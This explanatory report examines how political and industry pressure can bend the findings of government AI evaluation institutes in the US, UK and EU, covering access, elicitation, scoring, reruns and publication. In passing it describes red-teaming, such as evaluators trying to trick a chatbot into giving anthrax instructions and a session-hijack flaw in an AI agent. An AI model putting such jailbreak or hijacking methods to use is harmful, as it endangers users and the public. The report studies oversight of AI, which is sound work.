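# Protecting the findings of government AI evaluation institutes from political and industry pressure

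## What do government AI evaluation institutes do, and how can pressure change a finding?

A government AI evaluation institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and reports on their capabilities and risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments followed. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists ten members of the network that links these bodies: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of the institutes produce findings but cannot block a model's release or fine its maker. Their findings are useful only if readers can trust that they are based on the evidence.

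That trust is hard to secure because the institutes depend on people with a stake in the findings. Ministers appoint the directors and set the budgets, and AI companies control access to the models.

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025.

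### What the institutes test, and for whom

Evaluators sometimes attack a model to see whether it will reveal dangerous information. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Star, describes four UK AISI experts trying to trick a chatbot into sharing instructions for making anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. In other tests, evaluators give a model a few dozen or a few hundred tasks and count how many it completes.

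In a March presentation, NIST (2026) sorts the American tests into general capability (software engineering, reasoning, mathematics), national security (cyber, chemical and biological), quick assessments of Chinese models, and the security of AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. The AI Security Institute has a broader list, which also includes whether models behave as their makers intend, whether people could keep control of a model that did not, and how AI might influence people's views. Its parent department, DSIT, reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

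The main readers of the institutes' findings are government officials. CAISI writes reports and briefings for other parts of the American government, and UK AISI informs British policymakers and allied governments. Developers also use the findings, since testing a model before release can reveal a weakness while they still have time to fix it.

Almost everywhere, a government institute needs the developer's consent to evaluate a model before deployment. An unreleased model sits on the company's servers, and neither American nor British law requires the company to give the government access. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes the leading companies as voluntary partners. Westminster Brief records that the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked in the House of Commons in May 2026 whether it was time to review Britain's voluntary approach.

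The European Union is the exception, because its 2024 AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, does this work, so it is both a regulator and a tester.

| | CAISSI (United States) | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) | European Commission |
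| Legal basis | No statute of its own; voluntary agreements | No statute of its own; voluntary agreements | AI Act |
| Budget | $10m a year; about $15m in fiscal 2026 with a loan | £66m a year (about $89m) | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | No official headcount | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 in 2025, across all its tasks |

Two of these entries are changing. Andy Burnham's government decided in summer 2026 to disband DSIT, and Computer Weekly reports that peers asked for reassurance that UK AISI would keep its momentum while a new department was being set up. The government has also promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

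Canada and Japan have smaller institutes. Canada's is part of the federal industry department and started in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Japan's is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry.

Published figures for the American center's budget differ because they include different funds. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. That amount is the funding from Congress. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement accompanying the spending law, which sets aside "up to $10,000,000" for the center out of at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI.

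The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts CAISI's annual funding at about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan to a base of about $10 million. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for technology projects, and covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says UK AISI has almost six times as much money, a ratio that matches the $15 million figure, and more than three times the staff. The loan's schedule ended with fiscal 2026 on 30 September, so $10 million is the safer figure for the months since.

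In NIST's fiscal 2027 request, the administration asked for 34 new posts at the center and a budget of $27 million, up from a base of $11 million. IFP estimates that the center would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan.

### One evaluation, from question to publication

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model can break into a company's computer network without human help. Even if everyone reports their numbers honestly, someone could skew the result at any of eight points.

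**Choosing the question.** If nobody commissions a test, there is no finding. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the center to look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, but does not direct it to do the same for American ones. This difference may be justified, since an adversary's product deserves more suspicion, but a reader who sees only the results will learn about political slant in Chinese models and nothing about whether American models have it.

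**Getting access.** The developer decides which version the institute sees, for how long, and whether its safeguards are on. If they are on, the model may refuse a task it could have done, and a careless evaluator will record the refusal as inability. The institute doesn't need the developer's permission to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run it. The latest assessment on CAISSI's page covers one such model, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Published findings can therefore be weighted towards models whose developers could not refuse access.

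**Elicitation** is the prompting, tools and effort that evaluators use to bring out the most a model can do. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a given break-in on any single attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^*k*, which is 10% for one attempt and 65% for ten. Both figures are accurate, so an official who wanted a reassuring answer would only have to cut the computing budget. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that in July 2026 UK AISI asked readers to interpret any estimate of cyber risk in light of the computing budget behind it, and warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive."

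**Scoring.** Suppose the model completes 20 of 40 tasks. IFP points out that evaluators must then read through long transcripts, because a model may have brute-forced its way to an answer or failed only because the question was faulty. If four of the successes were cheats and four of the failures came from broken tasks, the score depends on which results the team checks. Checking only the failures removes the broken tasks and gives 20 out of 36, or 56%. Checking only the successes gives 16 out of 40, or 40%. Checking both gives 16 out of 36, or 44%. Chance adds to the uncertainty, since a score of 50% on 40 tasks has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. NIST's guidance document AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should be explicit about the statistical model behind their analysis, which would at least let outsiders see that margin.

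**Choosing comparators.** A score of 44% means little to a minister without another model's score to compare it with. If the best rival scores 60% and last year's leader scored 30%, the institute can write that the new model is well behind the frontier, or that its score is nearly one and a half times last year's best.

Someone has to interpret the score and state what it means in practice. The same data may support both "We found no evidence that the model can attack a defended network" and "we cannot rule out that it can." The choice of wording matters because most officials will remember it rather than the score.

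Before publication, an institute may send a draft to the developer, to check for trade secrets, and to security agencies, to check for details that would help an attacker. These checks are legitimate, but the developer or an agency can also ask for more cuts than they justify, or press the institute to move a caveat from the summary to an annex.

**Publishing.** Whoever controls publication can delay a finding until the decision it bears on has been made, or withhold it altogether. In June 2026, according to Transformer, the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Earlier that year, NIST's budget request had set a target of four published evaluations in fiscal 2027, or eight with the extra money. Such a target doesn't specify which models the evaluations must cover.

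### Four types of politicisation

Intelligence agencies have dealt with this problem for much longer, and their vocabulary applies here fairly well. Politicisation means bending a finding, or what an agency asks or publishes, to suit a policy or a leader. In *Fixing the Facts*, the political scientist Joshua Rovner argues that it usually begins outside the agency, when a leader oversells a policy, stakes their credibility on it, and then needs the analysis to match. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) takes up that argument and divides politicisation into four types. Curlee is a former CIA analyst who worked in the White House under Biden and Trump. Her article is a polemic against the second Trump administration, but most of her typology rests on older cases.

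*Direct manipulation* is a demand to change a conclusion, or the appointment of a leader who will change it. Curlee's example is from 1967, when General William Westmoreland lowered the estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam over the objections of a CIA analyst, Samuel Adams. At an evaluation institute, an official who has told Congress that foreign models lag badly might instruct the director to replace "about four months behind" with "far behind". Curlee thinks this type is the easiest to recognise and perhaps the rarest, because it leaves evidence. Manipulating an evaluation should leave more evidence than manipulating an intelligence estimate, since anyone with the transcripts can count the successes again.

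In *indirect politicisation*, leaders give no order but show which answer they want through the questions they keep asking and the people they admit to meetings. Curlee cites the 1970s, when the Nixon and Ford administrations kept up pressure for harsher estimates of the Soviet arsenal. For example, a minister might ask an institute for three papers on flaws in foreign models and never reply to its paper on domestic biological risk. The staff will notice, and they may then spend a month on elicitation for the next foreign model and a week on the next domestic one, while believing that they are setting sensible priorities. This type is the hardest to prove, and the eight steps above offer many opportunities for it.

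In *cherry-picking*, leaders leave the analysts' work intact but bypass it or use it selectively. Before the Iraq war, a Pentagon office passed raw intelligence to senior officials outside the normal channels, and disputed claims reached the public while the dissents stayed classified. A minister could similarly take a sound 60-page evaluation and quote only the one test in nine that supports a new export ban. Or a press office could release an alarming transcript without saying that the model produced it once in 500 attempts.

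*Retaliation* targets individual people. Curlee's recent examples are the dismissal of analysts and the withdrawal of security clearances that officers need to earn a living. In an institute, the lead author of an unwelcome report might lose the clearance that biological testing requires. The report itself would not change, but a year later, colleagues who had watched this happen would word their own findings more cautiously. Comparing drafts would not reveal that caution.

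### When a request to look again is legitimate

A minister's office can object to a finding without politicising it. Curlee quotes the scholar Richard Betts on how readily analysts and policymakers accuse each other of politicisation when they merely disagree. She also describes a dispute, as old as the profession, over how close intelligence analysts should be to policy. Sherman Kent, the founder of modern American analysis, wanted them to keep their distance. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, warned that nobody reads analysis that ignores the questions policymakers face. Evaluations do contain mistakes, such as broken tasks, the wrong version of a model, or a setting that stopped the model's tools from working properly, and an institute that refused all queries would repeat them.

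Someone making a legitimate request names a possible fault and accepts the result of the check, as when they ask, "Did you test the version that the company is about to release?" Curlee describes an illegitimate request, which concerned a 2025 assessment that the Venezuelan government had not directed a criminal gang to enter the United States. An aide to the Director of National Intelligence pressed the acting head of the council responsible for the assessment to "rethink" it. He held to the conclusion, and the director removed him. The administration maintains that it is restoring objectivity, and Curlee concedes that one of its reviews, of a decade-old assessment of Russian election interference, identified real problems, such as a compressed timetable. She objects to the criminal referral and press campaign, among other things, that came with that review.

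Polite requests to rerun an evaluation can bias its result, even if each request looks reasonable by itself. Suppose that a model's true score is slightly above a danger threshold, and that any single run has a 20% chance of landing below it by luck. If officials ask for a rerun whenever the score is above the threshold, and stop once it falls below, they have a 49% chance of getting the lower score within three runs. The bias arises because only unwelcome results are rerun, so an institute needs a rule on reruns that also applies to welcome ones.

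### Political pressure and industry pressure

A developer wants its own model to look capable and safe, and it can influence an institute by offering or withholding access, technical help and future jobs. A politician may want a foreign model to look dangerous one year and a domestic one to look harmless the next, and can use appointments, budgets and authority over the release of findings. When a public body comes to serve the companies it examines, this is usually called industry capture. It can develop without any threat, through shared assumptions and the body's wish to be invited back.

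Political and industry pressure often occur together. Critics told the Associated Press that closer White House oversight of CAISSI could lead to findings "altered or muted in deference to the tech industry", which would be industry pressure applied through government. Under its mandate, CAISSI is also industry's main point of contact in government and is expected to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which could confuse its role as a tester. Yet companies do not always want a weak tester. OpenAI, for example, has urged policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support.

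In Britain, the institute is linked to industry and government through its staff. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before she became UK AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would be the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Nothing suggests that these ties have changed a finding. Few people can test frontier models, and many of them learned to do so at AI companies. Transformer attributes part of the British institute's influence to its closeness to government.

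A safeguard against political pressure may not protect an institute from industry pressure, and vice versa. If a law stopped ministers from dismissing the institute's director, a developer could still refuse access to an unreleased model. A minister could still shelve the report even if the institute had a legal right to that access.

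## What political pressure has the American institute faced?

Between June 2025 and November 2026, the Trump administration renamed the American institute twice, dropped one director, lost another, took down an announcement about its testing, and told it to stop publishing model assessments. Much of the public account comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters. No source shows that anyone changed a finding, although several show that officials withheld or ignored findings.

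### A new name and mission, June 2025

The US AI Safety Institute was already in difficulty before the change. Fortune (2025) reported in February that its director, Elizabeth Kelly, was leaving amid fears of layoffs and that NIST had no permanent head.

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the institute's new name, CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards." The complaint fits the old institute poorly, because the institute had no power to limit anyone.

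The center kept its testing role after the change. Lutnick told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and to evaluate both American and foreign systems, but to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." The word "demonstrable" could matter a good deal, because a risk has to be studied before anyone can demonstrate it. Lutnick also asked the center to "enhance" American innovation and help secure American dominance of international AI standards, so it now had to promote the industry as well as test its products.

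An elected government is entitled to decide what its institute studies. The change comes closest to indirect politicisation, one of Curlee's four types, because Lutnick made clear which conclusions would please him without ordering any particular one. He did this in public, though, so readers of the center's reports can allow for it.

### The removal of Collin Burns, April 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the center. The department replaced him almost at once with Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

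*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), published in the Daily Signal on 23 April, gives the department's version. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. By this account, Burns was still going through the hiring formalities.

Other outlets describe a dismissal. Transformer reported that the White House stepped in to remove Burns four days into the job, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic, and SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* gives the same period and a similar reason. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House acted once it realised that he had worked at Anthropic. The accounts conflict on whether the department or the White House made the decision, which matters more than whether Burns had formally started.

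Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a supply-chain risk. KQ2 reported that a federal court had ruled against that designation by August.

The Post's account points to the quarrel with Anthropic as the reason for the decision against Burns. There was also a reasonable argument against appointing him, since he would have been testing the models of a company he had only just left. A rule keeping him out of Anthropic evaluations might have dealt with that, and the department did not make this argument in the statement Mitchell quotes.

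Burns's removal looks most like retaliation, though it differs from Curlee's cases, in which analysts suffered for their work. Burns had not had time to produce any, and if the press accounts are right, the White House punished him because of his former employer. The center's remaining staff could still take his removal as a warning, especially anyone about to sign a report favorable to Anthropic.

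Nothing suggests that the department picked Fall to change the center's conclusions, so the appointment was not direct manipulation.

### The deleted announcement, May 2026

On 5 May the center announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it evaluate models before release. Developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements also allowed testing in classified settings. The center said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

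According to Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, officials took the page down three days later, on Friday 8 May. The following Monday, Reuters reporter Rozen (2026) found an error message at the address, which later redirected visitors to the center's own site, as described in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately answered her request for comment. The notice is also missing from NIST's list of the center's news.

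The only explanation comes from the Washington Post's unnamed sources. According to Uren's summary of their account, the White House felt some "sensitivity" about the agreements, and Commerce officials were in a "knife fight" with national security aides over who should evaluate models. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had proposed a new evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence. The security side's allies also quarreled with each other. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a June clash between Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

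This was a dispute over who would control the testing, which does not fit any of the four types well. None of the accounts suggests that the people involved wanted a particular result. Two sources told Transformer in July that the center was still testing frontier models after the deletion. But the public no longer had an official statement of which companies had agreed to be tested, and on what terms.

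NIST lists only a handful of the center's 40 evaluations as published, so the center was keeping most of its results private well before anyone told it to stop publishing.

### What did the June 2026 instruction cover?

The Wall Street Journal first reported on 9 June that officials including Cairncross had directed the center to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause would last while the administration carried out an executive order that Trump had signed a week earlier. The center would keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. The Journal linked the decision to fears that advanced models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

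A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that implementing the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", but did not confirm the instruction or give a reason for it.

Later accounts are broader. Transformer wrote in July that the administration had stopped the center from publishing model assessments, and the Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November had it that the center "has stopped publishing its research." That last description is too broad. Since the instruction, NIST's list has gained assessments of three Chinese models:

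- GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June
- Kimi K3, from the company Moonshot AI, which the center assessed jointly with UK AISI in July
- GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August

Two guidance documents followed under the name CAISSI. One covers preparing for and responding to incidents during model training and evaluation. The other, a draft open for comment until 22 February 2027, covers measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do something.

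So the center never stopped publishing altogether, or did so only briefly. NIST lists the newest items first, and the order shows that the GLM-5.2 assessment was published before the July one. Any complete halt therefore lasted less than eight weeks, and the center had published so seldom that a gap of that length would hardly have been unusual.

The instruction most likely covered reports on models from American developers. Either it exempted Chinese models from the start, or officials relaxed it within weeks. An exemption would make sense, because the administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the center to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate". The available accounts do not show which happened, and Gizmodo's summary quotes no written order.

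On this reading, the instruction changed less than the headlines suggested. The most recent pre-deployment evaluation on NIST's list was conducted jointly with the British institute, before the center's June 2025 change of name. The center's reports on Chinese models include American ones for comparison. But it was publishing few, if any, reports about American models that the June instruction could have stopped, although the instruction did remove the possibility that it would start.

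The security argument for silence has some merit, since attackers may learn from a report on a model's hacking ability which model to use. But it is harder to reconcile with the July assessment, which warned the public that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Officials could reply that Americans need warnings about foreign products, while details of an unreleased American model might expose a company's secrets. That would justify cutting the details, but not obviously withholding the result.

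One consequence was that a company could report the government testers' conclusions for them. That summer the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models because of their hacking capabilities, then lifted the controls after about two weeks. Anthropic said that the center's researchers had tested its safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). The researchers may well have thought so, but the public heard it only from the company that benefited from the finding.

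The center's work also seems to have had little influence on the decision. Transformer reported that Fall's office had apparently tested the model days before it went offline, and that the outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. This is what Curlee calls cherry-picking, and the June instruction probably is too, if a developer's nationality decided whether the public could read about its model.

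It is also unclear when the pause will end. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office then declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them. Finishing the framework does not seem to have led the institute to resume reports on American models.

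### Chris Fall's resignation, July 2026

On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning after about three months. A department official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that his appointment had always been temporary and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Raman had taken office only on 30 June, so he cannot have been running the search for long.

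In April the department had introduced Fall as "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, without mentioning a short term. That does not disprove the later explanation, because departments rarely announce that an appointment is temporary. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the department gave no further details of the circumstances.

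The claim that the White House forced Fall out comes from Representative Ro Khanna, in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). Khanna first writes that Fall "resigned", but later that public reporting indicates the White House "abruptly ousted" both Fall and Burns. The Wall Street Journal article he cites appeared six weeks before Fall left, and the Transformer article describes only Burns's removal. Fall may have left under pressure, but the evidence supports a resignation for unknown reasons, so this report can't place the departure under any of the four types.

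The department promised a new director "in the coming weeks", but sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, the Associated Press reported that Raman was still doing the job as well as his own.

### Objections from a Republican and a Democrat

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, quickly objected. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, he asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that businesses had benefited from the center's warnings about security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The letter was mild, as Budd supported a role for the National Security Agency in testing, demanded no explanation and set no deadline. The press release had a firmer title, *Budd Calls for CAISI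 to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from China, sent Lutnick a more confrontational letter on 13 August. He asked for specific justification by 1 September for each director's departure, the deleted web page and the block on publishing assessments. He also objected that the center had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

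It is not clear whether the administration answered either man. After Khanna wrote, NIST published the GLM-5.3 assessment but no assessment of an American model.

Both letters rely heavily on rivalry with China. Budd's request would cover American models, but all his examples of useful findings are about Chinese ones, as are three of Khanna's four questions. This argument may be the most likely to persuade the administration. It also means officials could do much of what the two men asked without publishing anything about the models most Americans use.

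### Closer to the White House, autumn 2026

The second change of name had little to do with the center. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that an executive order directed the whole executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST last modified its general page on AI, now called *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, and CAISI became CAISSI at about the same time. None of the accounts links the new name to a new mission, so the change is hard to call politicisation of the center's findings.

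Having to use the president's term, "superintelligence", is a drawback for a center whose job is measurement. Researchers usually keep the word for systems that far surpass people, but the center must now use it in technical guidance about systems that may not.

In early October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. In the Associated Press story about the center's reporting line, published a month later, two former government officials said that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The story does not name the office, and its headline goes slightly further than its text by stating that staff "are reporting" to the White House. The White House did not respond to specific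 questions about the center and instead issued a statement about the new force and continued American leadership.

People who favour the arrangement told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the center prominence and perhaps money. The summer's events support the point about prominence, since the center's tests barely influenced the decision on Anthropic's models, and it might do better with direct access to the people who made that decision. Opinions differ on how isolated the center was. In July, Johnson wrote that the White House had "elevated" its work, while Transformer called the center sidelined.

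The argument about money is weaker, because the administration had already asked Congress for a larger budget through the usual process, and no source reports that the new arrangement has produced any funds.

Closeness to a leader is not necessarily improper. The British institute has it too, through Jade Leung's post as the prime minister's adviser, but that was a public position with a title. An informal line to an unnamed office may leave no record of who asked the center for what, which makes it a good channel for indirect politicisation. Neither former official is reported to have said that the center has been politicised in this way.

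### Has anyone altered a finding?

The critics quoted in November feared that officials might alter the center's findings, but they cited no case of this happening. Khanna's complaint about the missing censorship results comes closest, though he described material left out of published assessments and did not allege that anyone had rewritten a result.

This lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because an outsider would need an earlier draft, the test transcripts or a witness to catch an altered finding. The center has published no assessment of an American model since June, so outsiders have no recent text to check against a draft or transcripts. Former officials will not give their names for fear of repercussions, which suggests that a witness is unlikely to come forward.

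The Kimi K3 assessment is better protected because British testers took part in it and would almost certainly have noticed if the Americans had changed the joint result. When the center tests an unreleased American model without a partner, the only outsider likely to notice a changed result is the company that made the model.

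## How can AI companies influence an institute's findings?

AI companies kept unreleased models from the British institute in 2024 and again in September 2026, the second time at the White House's request. No public source shows a company persuading either the British or the American institute to change a finding. But companies have the means to try, and readers could not tell from the published terms of their agreements whether they had tried.

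### What a company can decide

When an institute needs a developer's consent to test a model, the developer can set conditions that can change the result. The simplest example is a time limit. Each extra day gives testers another chance to find a way around the model's safeguards, so a company that allows only five days may be able to announce, truthfully, that government testers did not find one.

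An institute's findings also depend on which version of the model the company provides. The law firm Burges Salmon summarised what OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2025 about tests by the two institutes. OpenAI gave the British testers "helpful-only" variants of its models, which do not refuse harmful requests, and let them read the reasoning of the system that detects misuse. The testers found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. With only the public version, they would often have seen that an answer was blocked without learning which safeguard had blocked it.

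A confidentiality clause could hide the conditions under which an institute tested a model. If a contract bars the institute from saying how long it had for testing or which version it tested, readers cannot tell a thorough test from a hurried one.

The developer also controls access to its next model. Suppose a team believes that publishing one blunt paragraph creates a 10% risk of losing access to the developer's next six models. The expected loss is 0.6 of an evaluation, so the team has a reason to cut the paragraph if it considers it less valuable than that. The team may sincerely believe that the cut protects its future work.

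But the developer also loses something if it restricts testing. In 2025, according to Burges Salmon, the American center found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for its user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of a session and impersonated the user. The center's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. A company would lose this help if it refused all testing but keep most of it if it allowed slightly too little time, so quiet restrictions are a more likely abuse than outright refusal. They are also harder to document, and no public case has emerged.

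### When companies withheld models

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that governments and AI companies would work together to test new models before release. The following spring, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release models without giving the British institute early access, and that Anthropic had not yet allowed pre-release testing. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, objected that companies could not go through the same process in every country. His objection is reasonable, since ten governments now belong to the institutes' network, but it does not explain why a company would skip the institute with the most testers.

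*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until the American government had tested them. Politico broke the story on 24 September 2026, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and announced that only some American organisations could use it. A senior American official gave the reason as "because they're American companies" and said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure first.

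Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports a second refusal by Anthropic that month, over Claude Opus 5.5, which it launched on 22 September, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. This part of the account is less certain, because neither company answered Kelly's request for confirmation. Once a model is on sale, the institute can test the public version like any other customer, but it has lost the chance to find a weakness before release.

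The administration then changed its mind, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times that cites a Telegraph report of 11 October. After the reversal, American developers were free to share models with Britain but not required to.

This was political pressure applied through the companies, but it still showed how weak the institute's position is. Anthropic could withhold a model without breaking any British law, and it could do so another time for commercial reasons.

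### What the published agreements provide

The American institute made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, describes them as a framework for access to major new models. In the May 2026 announcement that officials soon deleted, NIST said the center had since renegotiated its existing partnerships to match Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. The agreements themselves do not appear to be public.

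Britain has published more. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) are short, complete texts that cover much more than testing.

| Agreement | What the institute gets | Other business covered |
|---|---|---|
| US with Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024 | Access to major new models | Joint safety research |
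| US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Evaluation before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Joint research and help with best practice |
| UK with OpenAI, July 2025 | Possibly a new programme for sharing technical information | AI in public services, infrastructure |
| UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" to frontier models | Gemini for government departments, a version based on England's curriculum, automated laboratories |

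None of these four documents mentions a company's right to comment on a draft or specifies who may publish a finding. The British memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, and each is "without prejudice" to binding agreements. Any rules on confidentiality, comment and publication are therefore probably in separate contracts. Companies probably review findings in some form, but the public does not know how long they have, what they may object to, or who settles a disagreement.

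In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind had given it for Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to say, citing commercial and security sensitivities. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records his reply that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested". He added that the institute aims to publish results where it can. When a report is missing, readers therefore cannot tell whether the company refused access, the institute chose not to test, or someone held the results back.

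The institute has kept the details of its methods confidential and published selected results from the start. The trade association techUK (2024) explained that the confidentiality was meant to stop anyone from gaming the tests. That reason is sound, but the secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to notice if a company helped to weaken a test.

The British memoranda also cover business other than evaluation. DSIT, which oversees UK AISI, chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for the government website GOV.UK, and OpenAI is working with the Ministry of Justice, according to a ministerial answer of March 2026 in Parallel Parliament. A damaging finding about either company's models could embarrass ministers who had promoted them, although a government that relies on a product also has good reason to want to know its faults. The Google DeepMind memorandum addresses part of the problem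 by stating that participation will not help or harm the company in competitions for government contracts, but it contains no similar promise about evaluations.

UK AISI also does research with companies whose models it tests. Its *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announced shared data, joint publications and work on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If Google later argued that such monitoring made a new model safe, the institute would have to judge a method its own staff had helped develop. It could assign the evaluation to people who had not worked on the project, but they would know less about the method.

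### When the company publishes the institute's finding

A system card is a report that a developer issues with a model, describing its capabilities, its risks and the tests run on it. Cards have become a main channel for institutes' findings. Transformer noted in July 2026 that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found.

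Neither card lists any CAISI findings, and the reason is unclear. The center may have found nothing, kept its findings inside government, or reported them to a company that did not publish them. Its success with ChatGPT Agent a year earlier makes it less plausible that it found nothing, though that remains possible.

UK AISI published its own evaluation of the cyber capabilities of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and described the model as one of the strongest it had tested. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, as Transformer describes it, instead reports that testers found weaknesses in the company's protections. Judging the danger requires both kinds of information, because a weakness matters more in a capable model. The two documents cover different models, so comparing them can't show whether OpenAI left anything out of its card.

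The company's control over the wording may matter more than omissions. Burges Salmon's summary of OpenAI's 2025 tests links the dozen or more vulnerabilities found by British testers to fixes in the product, policy enforcement and filter training. Suppose that testers find thirteen vulnerabilities and the company repairs ten. It could still truthfully write that "external testing found over a dozen vulnerabilities and led to fixes". A reader would need the institute's own count to learn that three were still open.

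Cards also have advantages. They appear when people are deciding whether to use the model, and companies do print unflattering findings in them. They also suit an institute that does not work mainly for the public. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* defines the AI Security Institute's mission as giving governments "an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier AI systems". A company that misquoted the institute would risk a public correction, but issuing one could jeopardize the institute's future access. The institute could avoid much of this problem by publishing its own one-page summary on the day the card appears, stating how many days it had, which version it tested and how many vulnerabilities were still open.

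### Staff who come from AI companies, or go to them

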